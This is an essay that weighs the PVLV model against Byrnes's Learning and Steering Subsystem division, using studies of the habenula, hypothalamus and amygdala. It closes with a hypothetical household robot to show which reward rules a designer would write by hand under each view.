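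Some kinds of learning about danger may also need no separate signal, because the main dopamine signal could teach an animal that a cue has become safe. In *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning*, Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018) found that dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area of mice became more active when an expected shock did not come. The response appeared early in extinction, while the missing shock was still surprising, and correlated strongly with how well the mice learned. PVLV predicts this burst and uses it to train the D1 cells for "shock is not coming".

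### What extra signals require in advance

Each added training signal requires more to be in place before learning begins. PVLV needs a fixed label for each US and one formula for the main dopamine signal. Each supervised loop needs an innate rule for judging whether its reaction was appropriate, a path that brings the error to the right cells, and a path from those cells to the matching reaction. With 20 reactions, that would be 20 rules and 40 correctly matched paths.

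In return, the learned cells no longer need labels for good and bad. The judgement of value moves from the Learning Subsystem to the Steering Subsystem, but the evaluator's training still can't supply it.

A commenter on Byrnes's post asked how each dopamine cell would find the right part of the amygdala. Byrnes thinks chemical signals probably guide the connections during development, in which case the genome specifies the matches. He also considers the possibility that the axons spread out imprecisely and random activity before birth helps each loop find its matching reaction. The genome would then specify a matching procedure instead of every match, but this would still require more genetic information than broadcasting one signal to all the learning cells.

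## Whether the lateral habenula and the hypothalamus learn

In both PVLV and Byrnes's proposal, the lateral habenula and the hypothalamus do not learn what cues mean. Yet habenula cells come to respond to a tone that warns of a shock, and rats need certain hypothalamic cells in order to learn that a tone means food. Neither finding alone contradicts this view, because a fixed relay will respond to a cue that something upstream has learned about. The view is in doubt only if connections inside these structures store the meaning of the cue.

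### Habenula connections that strengthen during avoidance

In *Punishment-Predictive Cues Guide Avoidance through Potentiation of Hypothalamus-to-Habenula Synapses*, Trusel, Nuno-Perez and colleagues (2019) put mice in a two-compartment box and played a tone for 10 seconds before a foot shock. A mouse could avoid the shock by crossing to the other compartment during the tone, or stop it by crossing after it started. Each mouse had 30 trials a day for five days. The mice received a shock on about 83 per cent of trials on the first day and about 13 per cent on the fifth. Control mice had similar numbers of tones and shocks, but the tones did not predict the shocks.

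An optical fibre recorded the combined activity of habenula cells in nine of the trained mice. On the first day, the shock raised this activity but the tone hardly did. The response to the tone grew over the five days, while the response to the shock stayed the same. The control mice developed no response to the tone.

The researchers next looked for a change in the connections themselves. Habenula cells have two main kinds of receptor for glutamate, called AMPA and NMDA receptors, and connections often strengthen by gaining AMPA receptors. The ratio of AMPA to NMDA current in a slice of brain tissue therefore gives an estimate of strength. A day after the second session, it differed reliably at only one of three inputs to the habenula:

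| Source of the input | Ratio in trained mice | Ratio in control mice |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral hypothalamus | 2.2 (18 cells, 6 mice) | 1.3 (10 cells, 5 mice) |
| Medial ventral tegmental area | 1.6 (8 cells, 4 mice) | 1.5 (8 cells, 5 mice) |
| Entopeduncular nucleus (a rodent's internal pallidum) | 2.9 (8 cells, 3 mice) | 2.7 (6 cells, 3 mice) |

Two experiments suggest that the mice needed this pathway. In the first, the researchers used light to silence the hypothalamic axons in the habenula during the tone, and five mice learned less well than eight controls. In the second, they infused an antibody that damages AMPA receptors when lit, especially those a cell has recently added, and turned on the light an hour after the second session. The next day, these mice crossed during the tone on about 13 of 30 trials, compared with 18 for trained mice given a control antibody and 3 for mice that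 had never had the tone and shock paired. The treatment stopped the mice from improving, but they kept much of what they had learned.

This is the best evidence of learning-related change in a structure that both divisions treat as fixed, but the change did not last. A day after the third session, the difference at the hypothalamic input was no longer reliable, and a day after the fourth it had disappeared, although the mice were avoiding more shocks than ever. Trusel and colleagues conclude that the strengthening helps mice acquire the behaviour but probably does not maintain it. The strengthening also did not occur when a tone predicted a shock that the mice could not escape, which is the Pavlovian kind of training that PVLV models.

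*The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Punishment* (Jean-Richard Dit Bressel and McNally, 2014) found no role for AMPA receptors in the habenula in a different task, using rats. The rats were trained to press two levers for food, and then one of the levers also began to deliver shocks. They soon stopped pressing it, and blocking the receptors changed neither how they learned this nor how well they kept to it. The drug did make them move around more, so it had some effect. The results may differ because the mice had to act to escape the shock, while the rats had to refrain from pressing a lever. *Learning shapes the aversion and reward responses of lateral habenula neurons*, a 2017 paper, cites evidence that destroying the habenula impairs avoidance learning, which fits this explanation.

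### Whether the habenula inherits its response to cues

Trusel and colleagues found that each impulse released as much glutamate onto habenula cells as before, and took this as a sign that nothing upstream had changed. But they measured release in slices, where an electrode drove the axons, so the result does not show whether hypothalamic cells had started to fire at the tone in the living mouse. If they had, the habenula would respond to the tone even if the connections from the hypothalamus were fixed.

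Congiu, Mondoloni and colleagues (2023), in *Plasticity of neuronal dynamics in the lateral habenula for cue-punishment associative learning*, came closer to an answer by measuring transmitters in awake mice. One tone preceded a puff of air to the eye and another did not, and the mice learned to narrow the eye at the warning tone. The researchers used a microscope to track 339 habenula cells in 12 mice. With training, 121 cells came to respond to the warning tone with increased activity and 47 with decreased activity. When the researchers silenced the habenula from the start of the warning tone until after the puff, 10 mice did not learn to tell the tones apart, while 7 control mice did. Some of the light-sensitive protein used for silencing had spread to a neighbouring part of the thalamus, which may have contributed to this result. The mice could not prevent the puff, so the habenula's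 responses can change in Pavlovian training too.

Fluorescent sensors then measured how much of each transmitter reached the habenula. After training, glutamate, GABA (an inhibitory transmitter) and serotonin responded about equally to the two tones. Acetylcholine responded more to the warning tone, so its source may be passing on something learned elsewhere.

The glutamate result is harder to interpret. The two tones could activate different axons that release the same total amount of glutamate. If training doubled the effect of the warning tone's axons on habenula cells, those cells would respond twice as strongly to that tone with no change in glutamate, and the habenula would have learned the cue itself. But the warning tone could also raise glutamate near the cells it excites and lower it near the cells it inhibits. The average would then stay the same, and the habenula would be inheriting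 its response from its inputs. The sensors recorded only the average, in five mice for glutamate and three each for GABA and serotonin. Recording single hypothalamic axons in the habenula as mice learn the two tones would help distinguish these possibilities.

In PVLV, the habenula could inherit a response from the matrix cells of the ventral striatum, whose signals reach it through the pallidum. The model would predict a fixed strength at the entopeduncular input, since the learning happens further upstream. But the model has no route for a warning cue to reach the habenula through the hypothalamus, and Trusel's mice learned less well without that route. This result favours the route Byrnes proposed. It is only part of the test described earlier, because the researchers measured avoidance instead of dopamine and did not silence the striatal route for comparison.

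The mouse recordings raise a smaller problem for PVLV. In monkeys, the habenula responds less to a punishment the more the animal expects it, and the model reproduces this with its discounted expectation of punishment. In mice, the response to punishment stays stable even after the habenula has come to respond to the cue. *Reward and aversion encoding in the lateral habenula for innate and learned behaviours*, a 2022 review, suggests that the habenula may represent how unpleasant an event or cue is rather than how surprising it is. If so, the model would need to discount the expectation almost to zero in mice.

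### Dopamine pauses without a habenula

In PVLV, every dopamine pause passes through the unit representing the habenula and the rostromedial tegmental nucleus, so deleting that unit should abolish every pause. Tian and Uchida (2015), in *Habenula lesions reveal that multiple mechanisms underlie dopamine prediction errors*, damaged the habenula in mice and recorded from identified dopamine cells.

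| Event | PVLV with the habenula unit deleted | Mice with habenula damage |
|---|---|---|
| An expected reward does not come | No pause | Much weaker pause |
| An air puff | No pause | Normal pause |
| A cue for an air puff | No pause | Normal pause |
| A better reward than expected | Burst that grows with the surprise | Burst, but its size is less reliable |

The first result supports PVLV's account of missing rewards, but the next two contradict the claim that the habenula causes every pause. Mollick and colleagues can explain the pause at the puff, because they accept that the parabrachial nucleus might reach the rostromedial tegmental nucleus directly. The pause at the cue is harder to explain, because a learned signal must have reached the dopamine cells without the habenula, and PVLV has no such path.

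Adding a path that bypasses the habenula would be easy, but it would weaken the reason for sending shock cues through the matrix cells, which is that the amygdala appears to have no connection to the habenula. If cues for punishment can bypass the habenula, the amygdala could cause these pauses by some other route, and the missing connection matters much less. The main caveat is that the habenula damage was permanent, so other circuits might have taken over some of the habenula's work. Brief silencing would give them less time to do so.

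Recordings from 2026 also suggest that the brain handles missing rewards separately from punishments. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Internal Disappointment Meter Forces Behavioral Change* describes an experiment in which Kana Suzuki and colleagues recorded habenula cells that express the gene tachykinin 1. Mice poked their noses into a port for sugar water, and the cells fired in proportion to how far the reward fell short of what the mice expected. The cells responded only weakly to air puffs.

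Other habenula cells respond to punishment. Congiu and colleagues found that a foot shock excited 134 of 196 cells in anaesthetised mice and inhibited 37. Dopamine cells apparently don't need those signals to pause at an air puff, though the habenula may use them for something else, such as driving escape. PVLV can't represent this separation because its single habenula unit adds missing rewards and punishments together.

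### Hypothalamic cells that learning depends on

Sharpe, Marchant and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode Reward Predictions*, studied GABA-releasing cells in the rat hypothalamus. A 10-second sound came just before two sugar pellets, and another sound predicted nothing. The researchers used light to silence the cells only while a sound was playing, so they worked normally when the food came.

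- With the cells silenced throughout training, the rats spent less time at the food port during the sounds. They still did so in a later test with the cells working, although they had gone to the port and eaten normally whenever food arrived.
- With the cells silenced only in the test, after normal training, other rats also responded less to the sounds.
- With only the cells' axons in the ventral tegmental area silenced during training, nine rats came to respond more strongly to the food sound than eleven controls.

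The first two experiments used 16 rats each. A separate check found that silencing the cells did not change how much rats moved.

In PVLV, the lateral hypothalamus signals only the arrival of a US, so silencing it when no food is present should have no effect. It did have an effect, so these cells must do something the model leaves out. Sharpe and colleagues think the cells help store the link between sound and food. They explain the third result by proposing that the cells also send dopamine cells a signal of how much reward to expect. Without that signal, the dopamine burst at the food would stay large and the rats would keep learning from it.

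In PVLV, the patch cells of the ventral striatum cancel that burst. The third experiment therefore suggests that the hypothalamus also supplies an expectation of reward. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not record dopamine and the light went off just when the expectation should have been cancelling the burst. Silencing these inhibitory axons might instead have raised dopamine during the sound.

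The first two results do not require the hypothalamus to store anything. Suppose that a thought assessor in the striatum learns what the sound predicts, and that the silenced cells carry the value that the Steering Subsystem sends back to train it. Silencing them in a test would block the response. Silencing them during training would also spoil the learning. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a 10-second sound contains about 33 learning steps. The food would correct the assessor at the last step, but at the other 32 the returning value would be 0. The assessor would settle where these corrections balance:

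(R − p) + 32(0 − p) = 0

Here R is the value of the food and p is the prediction, which equals R/33. The real deficit was much milder, so these cells could carry at most part of the returning value. But the calculation shows that a relay with no memory could produce both results.

### Cells recruited by past learning

A second set of experiments from the same group makes these cells look less like a simple relay. In *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2021) silenced them while rats learned that a cue meant a foot shock. Silencing the cells made no difference in four rats with no reward training, compared with four controls. In seven rats that had already learned that a tone meant food, it slowed learning that a light meant shock, and the deficit remained when the researchers tested the rats with the cells working.

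The two experiments used different cues and different strengths of shock, so a third experiment compared four groups of six rats under matched conditions. Half the rats had seen a light paired with food, and half had seen the light without food. Silencing impaired fear of the tone only in rats with the food training. The groups were small, but controlling for past experience makes this result more convincing than the first two experiments alone.

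Something in the brain had clearly changed, but not necessarily the hypothalamus. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues accept that the lasting change behind the fear probably involves the amygdala, with the hypothalamic cells influencing how much the amygdala learns. Their computer model fits the data if silencing those cells blocks 70 per cent of the learning about the tone, but it does not specify where that learning takes place.

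The same cells seem to hold back learning about cues that do not lead directly to anything important. With the cells silenced, rats formed a stronger link between two cues, whether or not they had learned about rewards first. Rats are usually slow to learn about a sound they have already heard many times with no result, and silencing the cells removed this effect too. The 2007 version of PVLV prevented one cue from passing its value to another, and these cells may restrict such learning more weakly. But the 2007 restriction applied only to value, whereas the cells also restricted links between cues that had no value yet.

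Sharpe (2023) describes the lateral hypothalamus as an "arbitrator of learning" instead of a switch for feeding. In *The basolateral amygdala and lateral hypothalamus bias learning towards motivationally significant events*, Hoang and Sharpe (2021) treat the lateral hypothalamus and basolateral amygdala as parts of one system. This grouping crosses Byrnes's anatomical boundary between the Learning and Steering Subsystems, but it may still fit his division of their functions, since he also expects the hypothalamus to control what other areas learn.

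Newer experiments have identified ways for information learned elsewhere to reach the hypothalamus. Neuroscience News' *Memory of Food* (2026) describes cells in the septum that connect the hippocampus to the hypothalamus and adjust eating according to what has happened in a particular place. Byrnes puts both the hippocampus and the lateral septum in the Learning Subsystem, so he would expect this arrangement. Dopamine may be another route. In a 2024 study, *Stimulation of VTA dopamine inputs to LH upregulates orexin neuronal activity in a DRD2-dependent manner*, mice learned that a tone and light came with stimulation of their dopamine cells, and dopamine inputs raised the activity of one group of cells in the lateral hypothalamus. Since dopamine cells come to respond to cues, the hypothalamus could receive learned signals from them without learning the cues itself.

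### Stored settings and memories for cues

Byrnes accepts that the Steering Subsystem changes with experience, as do Chen and Macosko. Chen and Macosko give puberty, body fat and social dominance as triggers that alter the strength of innate drives, and compare the changes to "the updating of variables in business logic". Byrnes compares them to an operating system that modifies its own code under preset conditions. He says he would be very surprised to find anything like reinforcement or supervised learning in the hypothalamus. He once allowed a possible exception for learned taste aversions, but then noted that the cortex might be responsible for those too.

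The difference is easier to see in symbols. A mouse that grows more aggressive with each fight it wins needs only one stored number, a, and a fixed step, k:

a ← a + k after each win

The genome can specify what counts as a win and what a does. To learn about cues, a circuit needs a separate strength wᵢ for each input xᵢ:

response = Σ wᵢxᵢ

The genome cannot specify whether a tone or a light will predict the shock, because the experimenter chooses which one comes before it.

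*Hypothalamus-habenula potentiation encodes chronic stress experience and drives depression onset* reports that repeated stress strengthens the connections from the hypothalamus to the habenula, and that strengthening them artificially is enough to induce an "emotional status" in mice. This looks like a change to a setting, because one kind of trigger changes the strength of one pathway, with broad effects on the animal.

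Trusel's result fits this description less neatly because only the response to the tone grew with training. Hypothalamic axons also carry much of the shock signal, according to *The lateral habenula as a master regulator of innate and learned social behaviors*, a 2025 review. If training simply amplified everything the hypothalamus sends to the habenula, the response to the shock should therefore have grown too. Either that response was already near its maximum, or the connections active during the tone strengthened more than the rest. The second possibility would be cue learning.

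The timing suggests that the strengthening is a setting, because it faded within days while the response to the tone was still large on the fifth day. A lasting memory for the tone was therefore probably stored elsewhere. A temporary increase in the weight of warnings in the habenula could help a mouse while it is learning to avoid danger. The trigger would have to be quite specific, though, because neither unpredictable nor inescapable shocks produced the strengthening.

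The way reward training recruits hypothalamic cells also resembles a setting. This recruitment affected how rats later learned about a different cue and a different outcome, so one switch could in principle produce it. The link between a particular sound and food could not be a setting of this kind, so the defence does not cover that link if the hypothalamus stores it, as Sharpe and colleagues propose.

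### If the hypothalamus does store cues

If the lateral habenula and the hypothalamus learn, PVLV's claim that all the learning happens in the amygdala and ventral striatum would be false, but the model could keep separate systems for valuing cues and for cancelling expected rewards. The modellers would have to distinguish hypothalamic cells that detect food from those that predict it. If the same cells did both, a learned cue could trigger the signal that is supposed to confirm it, and the runaway loop that the 2007 rule prevented might return.

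Byrnes defines his subsystems by how they work, so he could move the cue-storing cells into the Learning Subsystem, much as he moved the pallidum out of it. His theory would still hold as long as other cells supplied innate evaluations to train the learned ones. But "hypothalamus" would no longer be a reliable name for the source of those innate evaluations, and each such move would make the division less useful for predicting what a given structure does. His objection to MOTIVATOR, which includes learned connections in the hypothalamus, would also be weaker. The problem would be much more serious if learning changed which outcomes the innate circuits treat as good. In Sharpe's experiments the rats learned what predicted food and shock, and nothing suggests that the value of food or shock itself had changed.

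The light-activated antibody could show whether cells store a memory or only pass it on, which silencing the cells cannot do. Researchers could teach rats one food cue, teach them another several days later, and then use the antibody to inactivate the AMPA receptors that hypothalamic cells had just added. If the hypothalamus stores cues, the rats should forget the second cue but remember the first, whereas they should remember both if it only relays them.

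## Whether the amygdala starts out blank

Byrnes puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so the question is whether the amygdala contains useful knowledge before the animal has learned anything. This is the opposite of the question about the hypothalamus.

PVLV gives each US its own amygdala cells from the start, and learning only attaches cues to them. Byrnes says the amygdala learns from scratch, so he expects it to be useless to the animal at first, even though its outputs lead to innate reactions in the hypothalamus.

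These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose PVLV's untrained network receives food worth 1. The food cells in the amygdala respond, and their signal reaches the main dopamine unit through the pedunculopontine nucleus. But the food also reaches that unit directly with a strength of 1, and the unit uses only the largest of the signals that can cause a burst. If the amygdala's signal is no larger than 1, deleting the amygdala would not change the burst. The food cells affect dopamine only once a cue can activate them. An amygdala could therefore have innate US cells and still learn from scratch in Byrnes's sense.

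We therefore need separate evidence on whether the genome or early experience assigns amygdala cells to USs in real animals, and on whether the amygdala helps an animal that has not yet learned anything.

### Cells that follow the outcome

Mollick and colleagues argue that US cells are stable, citing a 1999 study in which Schoenbaum and colleagues recorded from the basolateral amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex of rats. The rats sniffed an odour and then chose whether to go for a drink, which was sweet after one odour and bitter after another. In some sessions, the researchers switched which odour came before which drink once the rats had learned the pairings. Mollick and colleagues conclude that the links between cues and USs changed quickly, while the cells' assignment to particular USs stayed the same.

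O'Neill, Gore and Salzman (2018) describe similar recordings from monkeys in *Basolateral amygdala circuitry in positive and negative valence*. Some amygdala cells fired more for a cue that predicted reward, and others for a cue that predicted something unpleasant. On the first trial after the experimenters swapped the cues, the cells' responses to the cue did not match their responses to the outcome. Over about 20 trials, the cue responses changed to match the outcome responses.

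These results fit PVLV's idea that a cue gains its meaning by activating cells that already respond to an outcome. But the recordings came from experienced animals, so they don't show how those cells arose. Mollick and colleagues say only that the cells are stable "by adulthood".

It is also unclear whether the cells represent particular USs. The monkeys' reward cells responded to several different rewards, and even to the spot on the screen that the monkeys had to look at to start a trial. Cells that responded most to a cue for an air puff also responded more to a cue for a small reward than to one for a large reward. PVLV could explain this last result through competition, since cells for a large reward should inhibit the air-puff cells more strongly. It has more trouble explaining cells that respond to several different rewards. *Similar Neural Activity during Fear and Disgust in the Rat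 Basolateral Amygdala* (Shabel, Schairer and colleagues, 2011) adds to the difficulty, because PVLV would give the causes of fear and disgust separate cells. Mollick and colleagues accept that recordings from larger groups of cells show a more complex and distributed code than their model has.

### Activating the cells directly

Gore, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Representations of Unconditioned Stimuli in Basolateral Amygdala Mediate Innate and Learned Responses*, used a virus to make cells in the basolateral amygdala of mice sensitive to light if a particular US had activated them. Shining light on cells that a reward had activated caused reward-related behaviour, and shining it on cells that a punishment had activated caused defensive behaviour. The light could also replace the US in training. According to the review *Mechanistic Resolution Required to Mediate Operant Learned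 Behaviors*, the same neutral cue came to have opposite effects on behaviour, depending on which cells the researchers activated with it.

They then silenced the US cells for the punishment in mice that had already learned to fear a cue, and the mice stopped responding defensively to it. This is the best evidence for PVLV's account of how cues work, because the cue could not affect behaviour without those cells. If the cue had formed its own route to the defensive response, silencing them would have made little difference.

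A blank amygdala with innate outputs would give the same results. Suppose one zone is wired to cause freezing, and innate circuits correct it whenever the animal should have frozen. A shock is a good predictor of freezing, so cells in that zone would learn to respond to shocks early in life. Activating those cells would cause freezing, a cue could come to activate them through learning, and silencing them would block the learned response. The virus would label them as shock cells whether their response to shocks was innate or learned.

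O'Neill and colleagues describe another experiment that seems to favour innate cells. Researchers labelled amygdala cells that had been active during a good or bad experience and tried to associate their activity with the opposite kind of experience. They failed, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the networks for good and bad "may be fixed". But a fixed connection from each cell to its reaction would be enough to explain the failure, and the cell could still have learned which events should activate it.

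The word "innate" in this literature often means only that the experimenters did not train the response. *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala* (2018) reports what it calls the innate responses of mouse amygdala cells to cues and USs, but the recordings began four to six weeks after surgery, so the mice had had plenty of time to learn about food and pain. *The neural circuits of innate fear* explains that it is also controversial whether pain alone triggers innate fear. Pain may instead teach the animal to fear the place or cue that came with it. If so, the defensive behaviour that Gore and colleagues produced with light may not be the innate reaction to a shock.

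Lesion studies cited by O'Neill and colleagues pose a more serious problem for Byrnes. In these studies, damage to the basolateral amygdala impaired animals' unlearned responses to unpleasant USs. If the amygdala contributed to those responses the first time an animal needed them, it would not be blank in his sense. But adult animals could have come to rely on a trained amygdala for reactions that the brainstem once produced alone.

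### Cell types with different genes

If amygdala cells were identical before learning, particular genes would probably not mark the cells for reward and punishment. Kim and colleagues (2016) looked for such genes by giving male mice either foot shocks or the company of a female. A virus tagged messenger RNA in cells that became active during a two-day window. The virus tagged similar numbers of cells in both groups, but cells that responded to shock were more likely to express the gene *Rspo2*, and those that responded to the female were more likely to express *Ppp1r1b*.

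The *Rspo2* cells lay mainly towards the front of the basolateral amygdala and the *Ppp1r1b* cells towards the back. Bitter quinine and a predator-odour chemical mainly activated the front, while sugar and water mainly activated the back. When the researchers controlled the cells with light, they found that *Rspo2* cells were necessary and sufficient for defensive behaviour, and *Ppp1r1b* cells for reward-related behaviour. The two groups also inhibited each other, which resembles the competition in PVLV.

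PVLV has eight USs, but there are only two of these groups, and they match good and bad only loosely. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the shock activated only a small fraction of the *Rspo2* cells, and the female only a small fraction of the *Ppp1r1b* cells. The rest of the cells in each group might respond to other USs of the same kind, or to something else.

*Genetically- and spatially-defined basolateral amygdala neurons control food consumption and social interaction* (2024) describes further types, including cells that express *Etv1* or *Lypd1*. The researchers compared each cell's firing during a foot shock with its firing in the two seconds before. The shock excited 42.2 per cent of the *Etv1* cells and 28.6 per cent of the *Lypd1* cells. In an equal mixture of the two types, about 60 per cent of the excited cells would be *Etv1* cells, so excitation by shock is only a weak guide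 to which type a cell is. A cell's type therefore makes some responses more likely but does not tie the cell to one US.

The central amygdala also has distinct cell types. Cells that contain the enzyme PKC-δ carry information about the US to the lateral amygdala, part of the basolateral complex, which needs this information to learn fear. PVLV has no such connection, because its US signals reach the two regions separately. Cells that make somatostatin, a signalling molecule, don't have one fixed role, since they have produced reward-related behaviour in some experiments and defensive behaviour in others.

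Marker genes make it more plausible that development prepares some amygdala cells for defence and others for reward. They don't show that the cells contain information about shocks before the animal receives its first one. Byrnes's definition allows other innate differences between places, such as different learning rates, and these could require their own cell types.

### Outcomes or responses

Byrnes says he took the idea of amygdala zones from the PVLV authors and has only a minor disagreement with them about what the zones represent. In PVLV, each zone represents an outcome, so the same cells predict a shock whether the animal will freeze or run. Byrnes thinks the zones represent reactions instead, which means the cells that signal freezing would be the same for a shock as for a fox.

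Most conditioning experiments can't distinguish cells that stand for the outcome from cells that stand for the reaction, because the outcome and the reaction change together. In the 1999 study, the rats went for the drink after one odour and held back after the other. When the researchers swapped the odours, a cell that stood for the sweet taste and a cell that stood for going to drink would have changed in the same way.

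Experiments with two rewards are more useful. *Dopamine projections to the basolateral amygdala drive the encoding of identity-specific reward memories* (Sias, Jafar and colleagues, 2022) found that dopamine in the basolateral amygdala helps rats learn which particular reward a cue predicts. Related work from the same university found that different foods activate this region, and that rats need this activity to remember which sound goes with which food. Rats eat both foods, so a zone that only triggered eating could not distinguish between them.

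Other evidence favours zones for reactions over zones for outcomes. *Basolateral amygdala nucleus responses to appetitive conditioned stimuli correlate with variations in conditioned behaviour* (Lee and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings from five rats that heard cues for reward, shock or nothing. The rats did not always respond as expected, and the cells' responses to the reward cue varied with what the rats did. The 1967 stimulation experiment in cats also fits zones for reactions. However, an outcome cell could produce either result if a stronger prediction of food made the animal more likely to approach the food.

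Both may be right about different parts of the amygdala. O'Neill and colleagues report that damage to the basolateral part impairs behaviour that depends on which reward a cue predicts, while damage to the central part impairs more general reactions, such as approaching a reward cue. Mollick and colleagues describe the central amygdala as representing simple actions to take, although their simulation gives it the same list of USs as the basolateral part. A direct test would be to train animals to expect the same shock in a place where they can run and a place where they can only freeze. Only cells that represent the outcome, rather than the reaction, should respond equally in both places.

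### Matching cells in the amygdala and striatum

PVLV has fixed links from food cells in the basolateral amygdala to food cells in the ventral striatum. Mollick and colleagues call the evidence for these links circumstantial. It includes a roughly topographic projection, in which neighbouring cells connect to neighbouring cells. But they also describe the basolateral amygdala as having a "salt-and-pepper" arrangement, with cells for different events mixed together. If food and water cells are neighbours, a topographic projection will not keep food separate from water. The gradient that Kim and colleagues found could help to separate good events from bad ones, but PVLV needs links that match the cells for each unconditioned stimulus (US), such as food or water.

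Experiments that group basolateral amygdala cells by where they project have not found even a clean division between good and bad. *A circuit mechanism for differentiating positive and negative associations* (2015) used fluorescent beads, injected into the nucleus accumbens or the central amygdala of mice, to label the basolateral cells that project there, then paired a tone with sugar or a foot shock. Learning changed the inputs to the two groups in opposite directions, and activating the accumbens group was rewarding. However, O'Neill and colleagues report that many basolateral cells project to both places, and Kim and colleagues produced defensive behaviour by activating connections to the accumbens from one genetically defined group.

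Even if the match exists, the genome doesn't have to specify it. Food activates cells in both areas at once, and connections between cells that are active together often strengthen. Byrnes thinks that separate dopamine signals set up the zones in the striatum, and that the amygdala only supplies useful information for those zones to learn from. In that case, the connections that PVLV treats as fixed would be learned.

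### How early training could produce US cells

A small example shows how a blank structure could come to look like PVLV's amygdala. Suppose two cells, A and B, both receive one fibre signalling food and another signalling shock. The connections' starting strengths differ slightly by chance. When a US arrives, only the more active cell learns. The strength of each of its connections moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if that fibre is active, and towards 0 if it is not.

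| Events so far | A's connection from food | A's connection from shock | B's connection from food | B's connection from shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 foods and 5 shocks | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 20 foods and 20 shocks | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If learning on these connections then slowed down, a researcher who first recorded from the cells when the animal was an adult would find a food cell and a shock cell that stayed the same when cues began to predict different outcomes.

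Chance alone would put the cells that respond to food in different places in different animals, which conflicts with the front-to-back pattern. But the genome could produce that pattern by giving cells at the back slightly stronger connections from food inputs. Chance could also create a cell that responds to shock but triggers salivation. The separate training signals Byrnes proposes would prevent this. *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* (2021) gives the example of 47 dopamine signals training 47 outputs.

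### An experiment on young animals

Recording from newborns would not be enough, because spontaneous activity before birth could already have trained the cells. In a stronger experiment, researchers would prevent amygdala connections from changing strength, starting before the US fibres become active, and then record single cells the first few times the animal met a US. They would also need to silence the amygdala in other young animals to find out whether the first reaction to a US depends on it.

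Laboratory mice are unlikely to have met a predator, yet predator odour activated the front of their amygdala. This could be an innate response, or the brainstem or hypothalamus could have recognised the odour and sent a general danger signal to amygdala cells that earlier frights had trained. The timing of the recording matters here because Fos, the marker the researchers used, builds up too slowly to distinguish these possibilities.

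| Test in young animals | If the genome assigns cells to USs | If early experience assigns them |
|---|---|---|
| Record the first responses to a US | Different cells respond to different USs at once | Responses are mixed and separate with repetition |
| Block learning in the amygdala from before birth | Cells still separate by US | Cells stay mixed |

Neither row tests whether the amygdala learns from scratch, because innate US cells might do nothing useful until cues can activate them. The silencing experiment would test this. If young animals reacted normally to their first shock or predator odour with the amygdala silenced, Byrnes's view could still be right, even if the genome had assigned every cell to a US. If they did not, the amygdala would be doing something useful before it had learned. Byrnes writes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that minor exceptions, such as a small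 nucleus that controls some behaviour without learning it, would not surprise him. He could treat one small group of central amygdala cells as such an exception, but not most of the basolateral amygdala.

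## What a designer would write by hand under each division

Suppose a company builds a household robot for an elderly man who lives alone. The robot has wheels, two arms, cameras and a microphone, and its jobs are to clear the table, do the laundry, fetch things and keep itself charged. The builders can't know what is in his cupboards or what cheers him up, so the robot has to learn most of this in his home. But they have to decide beforehand which events will train it.

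### A robot built on PVLV's division

In place of food, water and shock, a PVLV robot needs its own fixed list of outcomes. A short version might look like this:

| Outcome | Detector | Label | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery charges | Current at the charging port | Reward | 0.6 |
| A dish lands in the rack | Weight sensor under the rack | Reward | 0.4 |
| The man smiles | Image classifier | Reward | 0.9 |
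| The robot hits something | Force sensor in the bumper | Punishment | 0.7 |
| Something breaks | Sound classifier | Punishment | 0.8 |
| The man cries out | Sound classifier | Punishment | 1 |

Each outcome needs its own cells in the robot's versions of the amygdala and ventral striatum, with labels that determine whether bursts or pauses train them. The builders also set the learning rules and rates, the gates that control when cells can learn, and the discount on expected punishments. They need a source for the timing signal, which a script supplies in the published simulations. Because PVLV produces only a training signal, they also need a separate system that chooses the robot's movements and learns from that signal.

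The designer doesn't have to write anything about what leads to a smile. If the man usually smiles when the robot brings his slippers, the sight of the slippers will come to cause a dopamine burst.

Choosing the formula that combines the outcomes is also a decision about values. Suppose the robot breaks a vase just as the man smiles at something else, and the robot expected neither event. Taken at face value, the 2020 formulas set the habenula's activity at 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which is slightly below normal and so causes no pause. The dopamine unit then takes the largest cause of a burst, which is the smile, and sends 0.9, so the broken vase has no effect on the signal. Mollick and colleagues designed that formula to match recordings from animals, and a builder who wanted the broken vase to affect the signal would have to change it.

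### The extra program in Byrnes's division

A robot built on Byrnes's division could use the same detectors, but the builders would not label each outcome good or bad once and for all. Thought assessors would learn to predict what the detectors were about to register, and a hand-written program would turn those predictions into a reward. A very small program might score each plan as

r = bc + s − 2h

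where c, s and h are the predictions for charging, a smile and a collision, and b rises from 0 to 1 as the battery runs down. Suppose the robot considers squeezing past the man's chair to reach its charger, with c at 0.9, s at 0 and h at 0.2. With a full battery the plan scores −0.4 and the robot drops it. With an empty battery it scores 0.5 and the robot goes ahead. The robot revalues the charger without any new learning, much as the sodium-depleted rats revalued the salt lever. But the builders may never have meant an empty battery to justify that much risk of hitting him.

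The program also needs an override rule for each assessor, such as one that replaces a charging prediction with 0 if no current has arrived after ten minutes.

Byrnes expects people to write most of this code by hand, as they usually do for reward functions in reinforcement learning today. But he allows that an automated search might set coefficients such as the 2 in the formula, and that the program might contain trained image classifiers, comparable to the circuits in the superior colliculus that recognise snakes or faces.

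### Three categories of drives

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts everything a programmer might put into a steering program into three categories:

- Category A contains what a system needs to become generally intelligent at all. His main candidate is curiosity, perhaps with a drive to pay attention to people and language.
- Category B contains everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, such as sympathy, guilt, hunger, disgust and the fear of spiders.
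- Category C contains anything else a programmer might choose, such as a drive to invent a better solar cell or to increase a company's bank balance.

The robot's dish sensor belongs to category C, while its smile detector is a crude attempt at category B.

Byrnes thinks a system needs innate curiosity mainly at the start of training. Later it can learn that finding things out helps it achieve its other goals. Curiosity also needs some direction, or the system might spend forever studying the shapes of clouds.

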